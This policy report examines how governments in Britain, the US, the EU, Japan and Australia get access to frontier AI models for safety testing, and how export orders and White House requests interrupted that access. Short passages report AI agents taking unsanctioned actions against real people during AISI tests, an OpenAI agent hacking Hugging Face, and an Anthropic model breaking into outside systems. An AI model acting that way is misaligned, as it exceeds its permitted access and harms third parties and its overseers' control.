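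DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is vaguer. The collaboration "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI, and the text does not mention pre-release access to models. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the earliest of the three, also describes a shared intention to work together.

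In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda in 2024 covering access to new models before and after release, according to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*. In May 2026 the US centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then NIST had counted more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. The centre had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue under updated memoranda. A new government can therefore change the terms of existing testing agreements.

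| Term | Britain and Google DeepMind | Britain and OpenAI | US centre, as announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Priority access to frontier models, joint research | Possible information sharing and joint research | Tests of ability and security, other research |
| Timing | No detail | No detail | Before and after release |
| Confidentiality | Data protection law applies; nothing on trade secrets | No detail | Allows classified testing; no other detail |
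| Publishing results | No detail | No detail | No detail |
| Liability | No detail | No detail | No detail |
| Computing costs | No financial commitments | No detail | No detail |
| Length and exit | 36 months, not binding, no exit procedure | Not binding, no end date | No detail |

In July 2026, agents under test at AISI acted against real people. As far as AISI knows, nobody was harmed, but if anyone had been, the published memoranda would not have settled whether AISI or the developer was responsible. It is also unclear whether a developer can delay or veto a report on its own model.

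If a developer supplies the tokens for free, a government's computing bill for testing that developer's models could fall almost to nothing. But the government would then depend on the developer for how large its tests can be, as well as for access to the models.

These public documents do not include anything the parties may have agreed on trade secrets, control over publication, liability, token costs or notice to leave, though other contracts may cover some of these points. Both DSIT memoranda leave room for binding agreements alongside them, and a separate research memorandum promises joint publications. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes the research memorandum as building on two years of collaboration, including model testing, so AISI and Google DeepMind must have had some earlier arrangement. The British memoranda are not binding, so a company could probably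 stop cooperating if it wanted to.

### June: the export order

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is built on Mythos 5, with safeguards meant to prevent users from using that model's hacking abilities. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Daring Fireball's *U.S. Government Directs Anthropic to Shut Down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it had to disable the models for all customers to be sure of complying.

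The department relied on its power to control exports of technology that could reach a foreign military or intelligence agency, according to Rep. Liccardo's office. The letter gave no specific reason. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that officials told the company they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method unlocked the hacking abilities in only one instance, and that the same method would get similar help from models already on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also argued that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

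In late June the department let a small group of American security firms use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. SC Media UK reported that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with checks on users' nationality.

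Foreign government testers very probably lost access along with everyone else. The order covered "any foreign national", and the wording that RUSI quotes has no exception for allies. It also applied inside the United States, so it covered AISI's British staff in San Francisco. On 16 June a minister confirmed to the House of Lords that both models were unavailable worldwide, but did not say whether AISI had kept any access. Export rules allow licences, so a private exemption was possible, but City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that a source gave "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain.

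AISI got Mythos 5 back less than seven weeks after the order. The model took most of the unsanctioned actions in the institute's July incident, so AISI was running it by 28 July. Only approved American organisations had access to Mythos 5 at that point, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. If so, AISI must have received an exception.

AISI had finished its pre-release tests before the order came, so it mainly lost the chance to follow them up. Without the models, it could not try to reproduce the bypass that had alarmed US officials or check whether Anthropic's repairs worked.

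Governments that did not yet have access fared worse. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to get Mythos, but ENISA started testing Mythos 5 only in September. The export order explains part of the delay, but the two sides also spent months negotiating what kind of access ENISA would get. In Singapore, a member of parliament asked whether the country needed continued access to frontier AI and, if so, how the government would protect that access from further American restrictions. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), replied that frontier models were helpful for specific uses such as advanced research.

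### September: the White House request

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times found that this was the first major model a company had withheld from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic said that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access.

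The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that it covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September.

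In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) reports that a senior official explained that the developers are American and that Washington had treated every new frontier model this way. The aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. This fits the executive order of 2 June, which includes a voluntary government preview of up to 30 days. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it.

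It makes some sense for a government to fix its own networks before a powerful hacking model spreads. That is a weaker reason to keep the model from a small group of testers in an allied government, whose work might reveal flaws sooner. The two governments could also test at the same time. If the policy had always been for the US to finish its review first, it had not stopped AISI from testing Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their launch in June, or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra around the start of September. The US review may have finished early in those cases, but outsiders could not tell.

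A White House official had told CNBC in July that companies' participation was voluntary. But CNBC also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of partners (summarised in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). Anthropic had particular reason to comply, because Lutnick could bring back the June restrictions.

The British government was restrained in public. The Cabinet Office stressed that AISI still worked closely with companies, "including Anthropic", and that no country could deal with the risks alone. Privately, officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist, and AI minister Kanishka Narayan lobbied Washington. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had backed down. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credits Narayan's lobbying for the reversal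 and lists Google DeepMind, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, among the companies whose unreleased models AISI could test again.

The two newspaper reports appeared 17 days apart, but the interruption lasted longer than that for Anthropic's models. AISI went without Mythos 5.1 for at least 40 days after its release and could not buy access to it. The interruption had less effect on testing of the three models of 22 September, which were already on public sale when the news broke. AISI could test them as an ordinary customer, but it lost the testing time before launch and access to any special version.

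According to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, the change left American developers free to give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The companies regained permission to share but no duty to do so.

### Is voluntary access worthless?

Some observers drew that conclusion in September. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, called any national AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute which depends on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* makes the milder case that access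 to frontier AI is a matter of national resilience and that decisions taken abroad can end it quickly.

They are right that voluntary access is insecure, but a government that refused to rely on it would have missed the tests and fixes it made possible. If the Financial Times is correct that Mythos 5.1 was the first major model withheld before launch, the voluntary system had worked for about two and a half years. AISI tested more than 30 models in that time or soon after. In a written answer of March 2026, Narayan said that AISI's tests had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release. That is a minister's account of a government body, but the companies' safety documents also list flaws that AISI found.

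These findings are also what AISI offers in exchange for access. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that AISI has more capacity overall than the US centre. American developers and officials therefore lose useful findings when they deny it access. This may have helped Narayan's case in October, though no public evidence shows it changed anyone's mind.

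The quick return of access is only limited evidence of AISI's bargaining power. In June the US government lifted the order for all countries after reaching terms with Anthropic, and Britain's request for an exemption seems to have made no difference. Only the October reversal was specific to Britain. Even a few weeks without access is a long time in this field. During the September gap, the companies launched at least four models that AISI reportedly could not test before release.

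The more serious weakness is that access failed for the models that mattered most. Both interruptions involved the Anthropic models that were best at hacking, and the US government intervened because of what new models could do. A foreign tester can expect to keep receiving ordinary models, but may lose access to the most dangerous ones when its own government most needs to understand them.

Another complaint is that AISI cannot stop a release even when it finds a problem. One member of the House of Lords said that the institute had found ways round the safeguards of Mythos and Fable, including some that could have yielded instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic released the models anyway. The minister did not dispute this. This is an argument for giving someone the power to delay a launch, though whoever held that power would still need a tester with enough access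 to find the problem.

### Statute, treaty or market entry

Peers have asked the government for a law. When one complained in July that AISI could not compel companies to work with it, the minister replied that the government would legislate where necessary, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief. A law would help if a company did not want AISI to test its models. It would have done little in June, when an American company that obeyed a British demand would have broken American export law. It might have done more in September, when Anthropic and OpenAI faced only a request and could have answered it by pointing to a legal duty in Britain. The EU has given its AI Office a right to test models, though RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give access to a body that also regulates them.

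Both interruptions came from a government, so an agreement between governments would address the cause more directly. A paper from the University of Surrey recommends negotiating guarantees of access this way instead of through commercial contracts. Britain and the United States already have a technology agreement, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*. In it they promise to advance the partnership between their two institutes through work on standards, a better understanding of advanced models and staff exchanges, but that passage does not promise access to any model. A stronger version could exempt named allied testers from export orders and set a deadline for the American review. Getting Washington to sign it would be difficult, because Washington would give up some control over its companies' most valuable technology. It could also break or leave the agreement later, although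 that would have more serious consequences for it than phoning a developer.

A government could also bar companies from selling a model in the country until state testers had examined it. That would give developers a commercial reason to argue with Washington on the testers' behalf. The rule would put much more pressure on developers in a large market than in a small one, where a company might delay its launch and leave local users with older models. It would give the government no leverage over a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to British customers, and would be hard to enforce against models that anyone can download.

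Some peers want Britain to build its own model, which would protect British users from another sudden cut-off but would not help AISI find out what the American models can do.

A government that can get none of these would still benefit from better wording in its agreements with developers. A developer could promise to tell the tester when another government asks it to withhold a model, to hand the model over on the day that government's review ends, and to maintain existing access unless the law forbids it. These promises would not have overridden the June order, but in September AISI would have known why Mythos 5.1 had not arrived and when to expect it.

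## The EU AI Office: a legal right to test

British and American officials test closed models with the developers' permission, while EU law can require a developer to give testers access. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses. But developers appear to have voluntarily offered all the frontier models that EU bodies are known to have received in 2026.

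### From a request for documents to a recall

The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if these fail. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the first of these powers, in Article 91 of the Act, lets the Office demand technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on a model. A company that gives incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine, whereas AISI has no comparable penalty for a developer that misleads it.

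Article 92 gives the Office the right to test a model on two grounds, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page. The Office may check whether a company is obeying the Act if the documents it obtained under Article 91 are insufficient. It may also investigate a "systemic risk", a category that includes weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks and loss of control over a model. An alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such an investigation, but is not required. The second ground is more useful for testing frontier models, because the Office need not first show that a company's documents were insufficient. In both cases, the Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. When it requests access, it must give its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

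The Act mentions access through an API (the connection that customers' software uses) and access to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes much further, allowing the Commission to ask for the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission may also ask for everything the developer's own employees can use. It can set a minimum connection speed, so that a company cannot provide a connection too slow for hundreds of long runs. The developer must remove any constraint that would "materially impede" a proper evaluation. This probably covers training to refuse harmful requests, although the regulation does not mention refusals. No published British or American agreement grants this much access.

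The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. This would keep the test questions hidden from the company, a protection that testers in other countries have to negotiate. But logs also help a developer notice a stolen password or an agent attacking an outside system. If the Commission has them switched off, its own staff will need to watch for both.

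Outside experts can run the tests on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can find them through an open call, keep a standing list, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Before appointing an expert, it must assess their information security and consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI company, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object to an expert and give reasons, but has no veto.

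If the Office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the company to fix it. In the most serious cases, the Commission can restrict a model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model. A company can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. In an emergency, the Commission can act on a preliminary finding, for instance by keeping a model off the market before opening proceedings that could lead to a fine.

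The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. The 3% limit also applies to refusing access, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, although Christoph gives a limit of 1% for refusal. The company has a right to be heard before it is fined. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so the Office's evidence has to satisfy judges as well as engineers.

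### What the Office has asked for since August

The detailed rules on access entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. On 24 August, the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties.

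Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked how much access they give to outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' safety recommendations. Some developers did not receive these questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them. More than 30 companies received separate requests about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

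In October Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the requests, which concerned the summer's incidents. An OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. The topics Virkkunen listed in October closely match those she gave in August, so these may be the same requests.

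Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But reports up to early December describe only requests for information, with no evaluation under Article 92 and no fine. This pace is not unusual for the Commission. Christoph points out that it opened several cases under its law on online platforms soon after that law took effect, and none produced a fine in the first year. But the pace is slow compared with AI development. OpenAI, for example, launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna within a month of the first requests.

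### Forty people in the safety unit

Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the Office employed more than 140 people in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández said in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. The lower figure may reflect departures or a different way of counting.

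On 31 July the Associated Press reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies (McNeil 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). If all of them are new and nobody has left, the Office would have about 180 people. Few of them seem to have joined the safety unit by the autumn, because *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk 2026) cites a New York Times article from late September that still gives the unit about 40 people. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, a post it had been trying to fill since at least December 2024, when applications closed.

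Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025) explains why recruitment took so long. The Office advertised salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000. These are worth more than they look because EU staff pay little tax, but the top AI companies pay many technical staff over a million dollars a year. AISI has advertised research posts at up to £145,000 (about $193,000). András Baneth, an expert on EU staffing, blames the Commission's rigid pay scales, which leave managers little room to offer a good engineer more.

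Unlike AISI, the Office can hire only EU citizens. It also faces political pressure to balance nationalities among the 27 member states, although Baneth doubts any written rule requires this. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface says few European citizens have the right skills, and many of those who do have moved to the United States or to cities such as London and Paris. Applicants willing to live in Brussels wait several months for a decision. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, says some took other jobs while they waited.

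The Office has still attracted good people, including Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI and Simon Möller from Google. But at least two of its staff left for AISI in 2025. Transformer also cites figures from the Center for Future Generations that put the Office's funding at €46.5 million, compared with the £100 million AISI started with, though the two sums may cover different periods.

Critics think the Office needs far more people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units alone should have at least 200 staff. The think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Neither number is directly comparable to the safety unit's staff of 40, because both include people who check legal compliance.

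Forty people would be enough to run some serious tests. The US centre does so with a similar number, and it can borrow weapons experts from other agencies. But the Office also has well over 100 responsibilities under the Act, and its staff have to read replies from dozens of companies, so it needs another 40 engineers more urgently than a stronger law. Christoph noted in May that a pending amendment to the Act would add more AI systems to the Office's workload.

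### What €9 million can buy

Contractors are supposed to supply some of the missing skills. In 2025 the Office announced a tender worth €9.08 million for technical help with assessing the risks of general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes its six lots:

| Lot | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks |
| 2 | Cyber-attacks |
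| 3 | Loss of control over a model |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation of people |
| 5 | Wider risks to society |
| 6 | Software and computing infrastructure for testing agents |

For each of the first five lots, the contractor is to hold workshops on how harm could occur, develop tests, write a standard procedure and reporting template for risk assessments, and monitor the risk. The newsletter came out before the Commission had chosen any contractors. The €9.08 million is the announced value of the contracts, not the amount spent.

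Divided equally, the tender would provide about €1.5 million (roughly $1.8 million) per lot. An average lot could therefore pay for a set of questions or a modest cyber range, but not for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, which cost $1.9 million. The money also has to cover the workshops, monitoring and upkeep of the tests.

The Office can sensibly buy question sets, simulated networks and the software that runs them. A contractor can build these once and the Office can use them on many models, provided the contract lets it keep and change them. The Office can also hire specialists to mark answers in biology or chemistry, since it would struggle to employ an expert in every field. Finding experts on nuclear weapons is harder, because France is the only EU country that has such weapons and would have to decide whether to lend its experts.

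Some of the work has to stay with officials. They draft the decision that demands access, and if they do not know which version of the model to ask for, the company may send one that passes easily. They also have to set the token budget, because a contractor on a fixed price saves money by running fewer and shorter attempts, which makes a model look less capable than it is. Someone in the Office has to be able to read the transcripts, rerun a sample and defend the conclusion in court. This requires a small team of very good engineers, at least some of whom have time for work other than managing contracts.

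The independence rules make outside testers harder to find. Christoph describes the pool of qualified evaluators as even smaller than the Office's own unit, and many of the best have worked for the companies whose models they would test. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, because the Commission only has to take it into account. The Commission may have almost nobody left to appoint if it is strict about such contracts, but if it is lenient, a company facing a fine could easily argue that the evaluation was unsound, particularly when the expert has worked for a rival.

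### Five months to reach Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of mostly American companies and to some government agencies, but not to the EU. By 11 May the Commission had been trying for weeks to get access and had held "four or five meetings" with Anthropic, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026). OpenAI had offered its own cybersecurity model, ChatGPT 5.5-Cyber, to the AI Office, businesses and governments, along with briefings from its engineers.

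Part of the explanation is that the White House opposed wider access to Mythos on security grounds, but AISI was also foreign and got access. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested that Anthropic might have wanted only the best outside testers, with as little risk of leaks and as little bureaucracy as possible. Law called the AI Office "an unknown quantity", whereas AISI had a proven track record. This is an outsider's guess about Anthropic's motives, but it fits the Office's position in May, when it was about two years old, had no power to demand a model, and had published nothing like AISI's tests.

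At the end of May, Anthropic changed its position and told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing, Bloomberg reported on 1 June. Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for letting selected organisations test Mythos before a wider release. After the American export order of 12 June, ENISA was cut off, while some early users, including the security firm Dragos and the network company Cisco, kept the preview version, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

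ENISA may never have had working access. On 1 July, the day after Washington withdrew the order, the Commission said that Anthropic's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access". MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports that the Commission promised to step up its talks with the company.

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months before the confirmation and, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026), had released Mythos 5 to selected partners three months before it. Anthropic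 had by then also released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA still could not access, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

The access came less than six weeks after the Commission gained its new powers, so the threat of a formal demand may have helped. But Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, and the company had made its offer two months before the powers existed. The model also went to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office, but the Office will not learn much from ENISA's tests about biological weapons or loss of control.

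*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), by the think tank CEPS, draws on the episode to argue that the EU should not have to ask a private American company for permission to examine a threat to its own infrastructure, and that the Office must be able to test hacking ability in-house. CEPS is right that the Office needs the skill, but asking permission is harder to avoid, at least for a model that the company does not sell in Europe.

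### Models that Europeans cannot buy

The Act's duties on developers mainly concern models they place on the EU market. Uuk's newsletter, summarising the New York Times, says the Act generally exempts testing before release, which made it unclear whether the Act could be enforced over the Hugging Face hack. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape while a company is testing them. If the exemption applies, the EU's legal right to test is weakest before release, which is when AISI does its most valuable work.

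The Commission has some arguments that the law covers models not yet on sale in Europe. Companies must tell it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. That duty would make little sense if the law did not apply to a model until its launch. The power to keep a model off the market in an emergency also implies that the Commission can act before a sale. And because Fable 5 is built on Mythos 5, the Commission could argue that selling Fable 5 in Europe brings Mythos 5 under the law too. No court has ruled on any of these arguments, and being told that a model exists does not give the Commission the right to test it.

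In practice, the Commission can instead rely on companies' wish to sell in Europe. A company that plans to sell a model there knows that the Office can demand access later, so it may prefer to settle any problems before the launch. This leverage is weaker for a model like Mythos 5, which Anthropic could keep out of Europe without losing much, and it could not have overridden the American export order in June.

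For models that are on sale, the limits on testing are practical. The Commission can demand a copy of the weights, but it would need highly secure computers and staff to run the model on them. The July regulation also allows testing inside the developer's systems, which avoids that problem. The European AI Office has invited people to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk, which probably means tests of this kind. The testers would still need secure computers for their questions and results, and they would depend on the company's equipment while investigating the company.

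A good first use of Article 92 would be a hacking test of one model already on sale in the EU, run inside the developer's systems. The safety unit has the most experience in cybersecurity, and hacking tests require the least secret information. The Office could publish the number of attempts, the token budget and the results, as AISI does. Developers would then have some evidence of how well the Office tests models before it asked for access to one as sensitive as Mythos.

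## Japan, Australia and Singapore: institutes with a few million a year

Japan, Australia and Singapore each set up an AI safety institute on a yearly budget that would fund Britain's AISI for about a month or less. Japan's institute has mostly written guides for businesses. Singapore's works on testing methods and on how models behave in different languages, while Australia's, the newest, covers almost the whole range of AI risks. Japan has since found much more money for its institute and wants it to test frontier models itself.

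### Japan: about 30 people and a goal of 200

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) opened in February 2024. Its secretariat is in the IPA, a public technology agency that answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies take part in its work, along with five technical bodies (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). Its director, Akiko Murakami, is also the chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo.

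The 31 staff in the Cabinet Office's comparison with Britain and the United States include people who also hold posts at the IPA or at RIKEN, a national research institute. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) gives a total of about 30 for March 2026, including part-time staff, so the full-time equivalent was lower. According to the report, AI specialists are scarce, and civil service pay restrictions make them harder to recruit. The institute also describes itself as a "virtual organization" whose members follow different rules for handling information, which makes it hard to act quickly.

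The same comparison lists J-AISI's funding as ¥380 million, about £1.9 million at the Cabinet Office's rate of ¥200 to the pound. That figure covers only the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 and is out of date. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 provided ¥8.8 billion (£44 million) to strengthen the institute, 23 times as much. At the Cabinet Office's exchange rates, that single budget is nearly six times the US centre's yearly appropriation.

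Much of the money will go to companies outside the institute. In *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*, its January 2026 response to proposals from the governing party, the Cabinet Office said it would transfer the money to the economy ministry, which would pass it to the IPA. Under the ministry's plan, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), the IPA would then hire companies to do much of the work. The plan's targets include one guide, one tool for assessing the risks of the newest systems, three datasets and one evaluation program. These would help companies that build products on AI, but none of them is a test result for a frontier model.

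Japan's Cabinet Office lists four uses for the ¥8.8 billion. Only one mentions frontier models: a study of how to test them in advance, as a step towards a dedicated test facility. The other three are the safety of Japanese-language output, guidelines and checking tools for agents, and research on robots that work alongside people.

J-AISI's funding in later years is also unclear. In its budget request for fiscal 2027, *令和９年度予算概算要求の概要* (2026), the Cabinet Office asks for ¥100.9 billion for a programme to spread AI through particular industries. The programme includes safety and risk evaluation of advanced AI, but the request gives no separate amount for it. The Cabinet Office has said it still needs to find a stable source of funds, and it may need a change in the law to become one of the institute's supervising bodies.

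In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200 people at J-AISI, as many as the British institute has. That month, Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported that a draft national plan called for doubling the staff "immediately". The Cabinet Office's roadmap is slower, with 60 people in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, and it sets no date for reaching 200. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office's slides on AI policy, *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026), still described the doubling as yet to happen. If 200 people cost as much per person as AISI's staff do, J-AISI would need about ¥13 billion a year, 1.5 times the whole 2025 supplement.

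J-AISI has been recruiting researchers and engineers, and the economy ministry and the IPA are changing its pay rules so that it can offer more than normal civil service salaries. The government has asked ministries to lend J-AISI 13 officials for a year or two each. Five would work mainly on guidelines and certification for fields such as health care and robotics, and three would help run the institute. Only three would work on AI security and national security, so the borrowed officials will do little for frontier testing, and J-AISI will have to build that team from the people it hires.

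The institute's work up to March 2026 reflects its staff. It published guides on what to check in an AI system, how to attack one to find its weaknesses, how to manage data and how a company should set up the job of chief AI officer. It helped write international standards and brought more than 30 organisations into trials in fields such as robotics and health care. It also released a free evaluation tool, which the Cabinet Office says NEC and other contractors built. Another national institute prepared the Japanese-language test data that J-AISI shared abroad. J-AISI had not checked models for hidden backdoors or for attempts to steer what users think, both of which the Cabinet Office considers relevant to national security.

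The institute's priorities are changing. By July 2026 it had gone from six teams to three, one of them for evaluation and research. The Cabinet Office wants it to first build a place to run tests, then test whether frontier models can be misused, including to help make chemical and biological weapons.

J-AISI cannot force a developer to provide those models because it is not a regulator. Hogan Lovells' *Post Election Japan* notes that it issues no fines or approvals. The governing party wants developers around the world to ask J-AISI to test their models before release. J-AISI's main agreement so far is a 2025 memorandum with Anthropic. The terms the Cabinet Office lists do not include access to unreleased models, although the Cabinet Office hopes J-AISI can test new products from companies that sign such memoranda.

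In May 2026 the Japanese government and Japanese companies were promised access to Claude Mythos within two weeks so that they could prepare their defences, according to The Nation's *Japan to receive early access to Claude Mythos AI model from Anthropic* (2026). It is unclear whether the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) was among the recipients. In a presentation that month, J-AISI said it was still working towards being able to evaluate AI itself, as AISI does, so it could have done little with the model quickly even if it did get it. The two weeks ended on 5 June, and a week later the American export order stopped foreign access to the newer Mythos 5.

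### Australia: a wide remit on A$7 million a year

The Australian government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) gives the institute's budget as A$29.4 million over four years. That is about A$7.4 million a year, or £3.8 million at the exchange rate implied by Weatherall's comparison with Britain. If each technical employee cost US$350,000 a year, as IFP estimates for the US centre, the budget would pay for about 15 people, with nothing left for computing.

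Testing new models is only one of the Australian institute's three tasks, although Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, has called the institute "a national testing capability". It must also help regulators and agencies respond to new risks, and shape how companies develop AI and how countries govern it. Its head, Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, plans to deal with both frontier risks and harms that already affect Australians, especially the most vulnerable.

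By July 2026 the institute was working with the Gradient Institute on a study of what can go wrong when AI agents interact unsupervised, and with CSIRO, the national science agency, on alignment. Both projects make sensible use of expertise the country already has, but a minister could not use either to find out whether a particular new model can break into a hospital's network.

Critics want much more money. Chaney, a member of the Australian parliament, points out in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026) that Britain's institute gets 16 times as much as Australia's. This is about right, since Weatherall puts the British allocation at A$460 million. Chaney proposes A$100 million a year (about £52 million), close to the £60 million a year in Britain's four-year settlement. She also argues that a government without technical expertise may resort to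 heavy-handed regulation that holds back innovation. Weatherall reports that proposals for a significantly larger budget had strong support at a forum in Sydney in July.

Chaney is less convincing when she says Britain got early access to models because of its larger budget. AISI's well-known recruits probably mattered at least as much, and Australia could try to hire such people without spending A$100 million a year.

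Australia has a memorandum with Anthropic, which the company announced around the start of April 2026. GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026) reports that Anthropic made three promises related to safety: to share what it learns about new abilities and risks, to take part in joint safety and security evaluations, and to do research with Australian universities. Anthropic will also give the government data on how people use AI at work.

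The reported terms do not mention access before release. A joint evaluation could involve an unreleased model, but Anthropic could also keep its promise by testing one already on sale. It is unclear whether any early access has followed. About a month after the announcement, Chaney still presented early access to Mythos as an advantage Britain had gained, and suggested that Australia's institute might be unable to contribute much to such tests.

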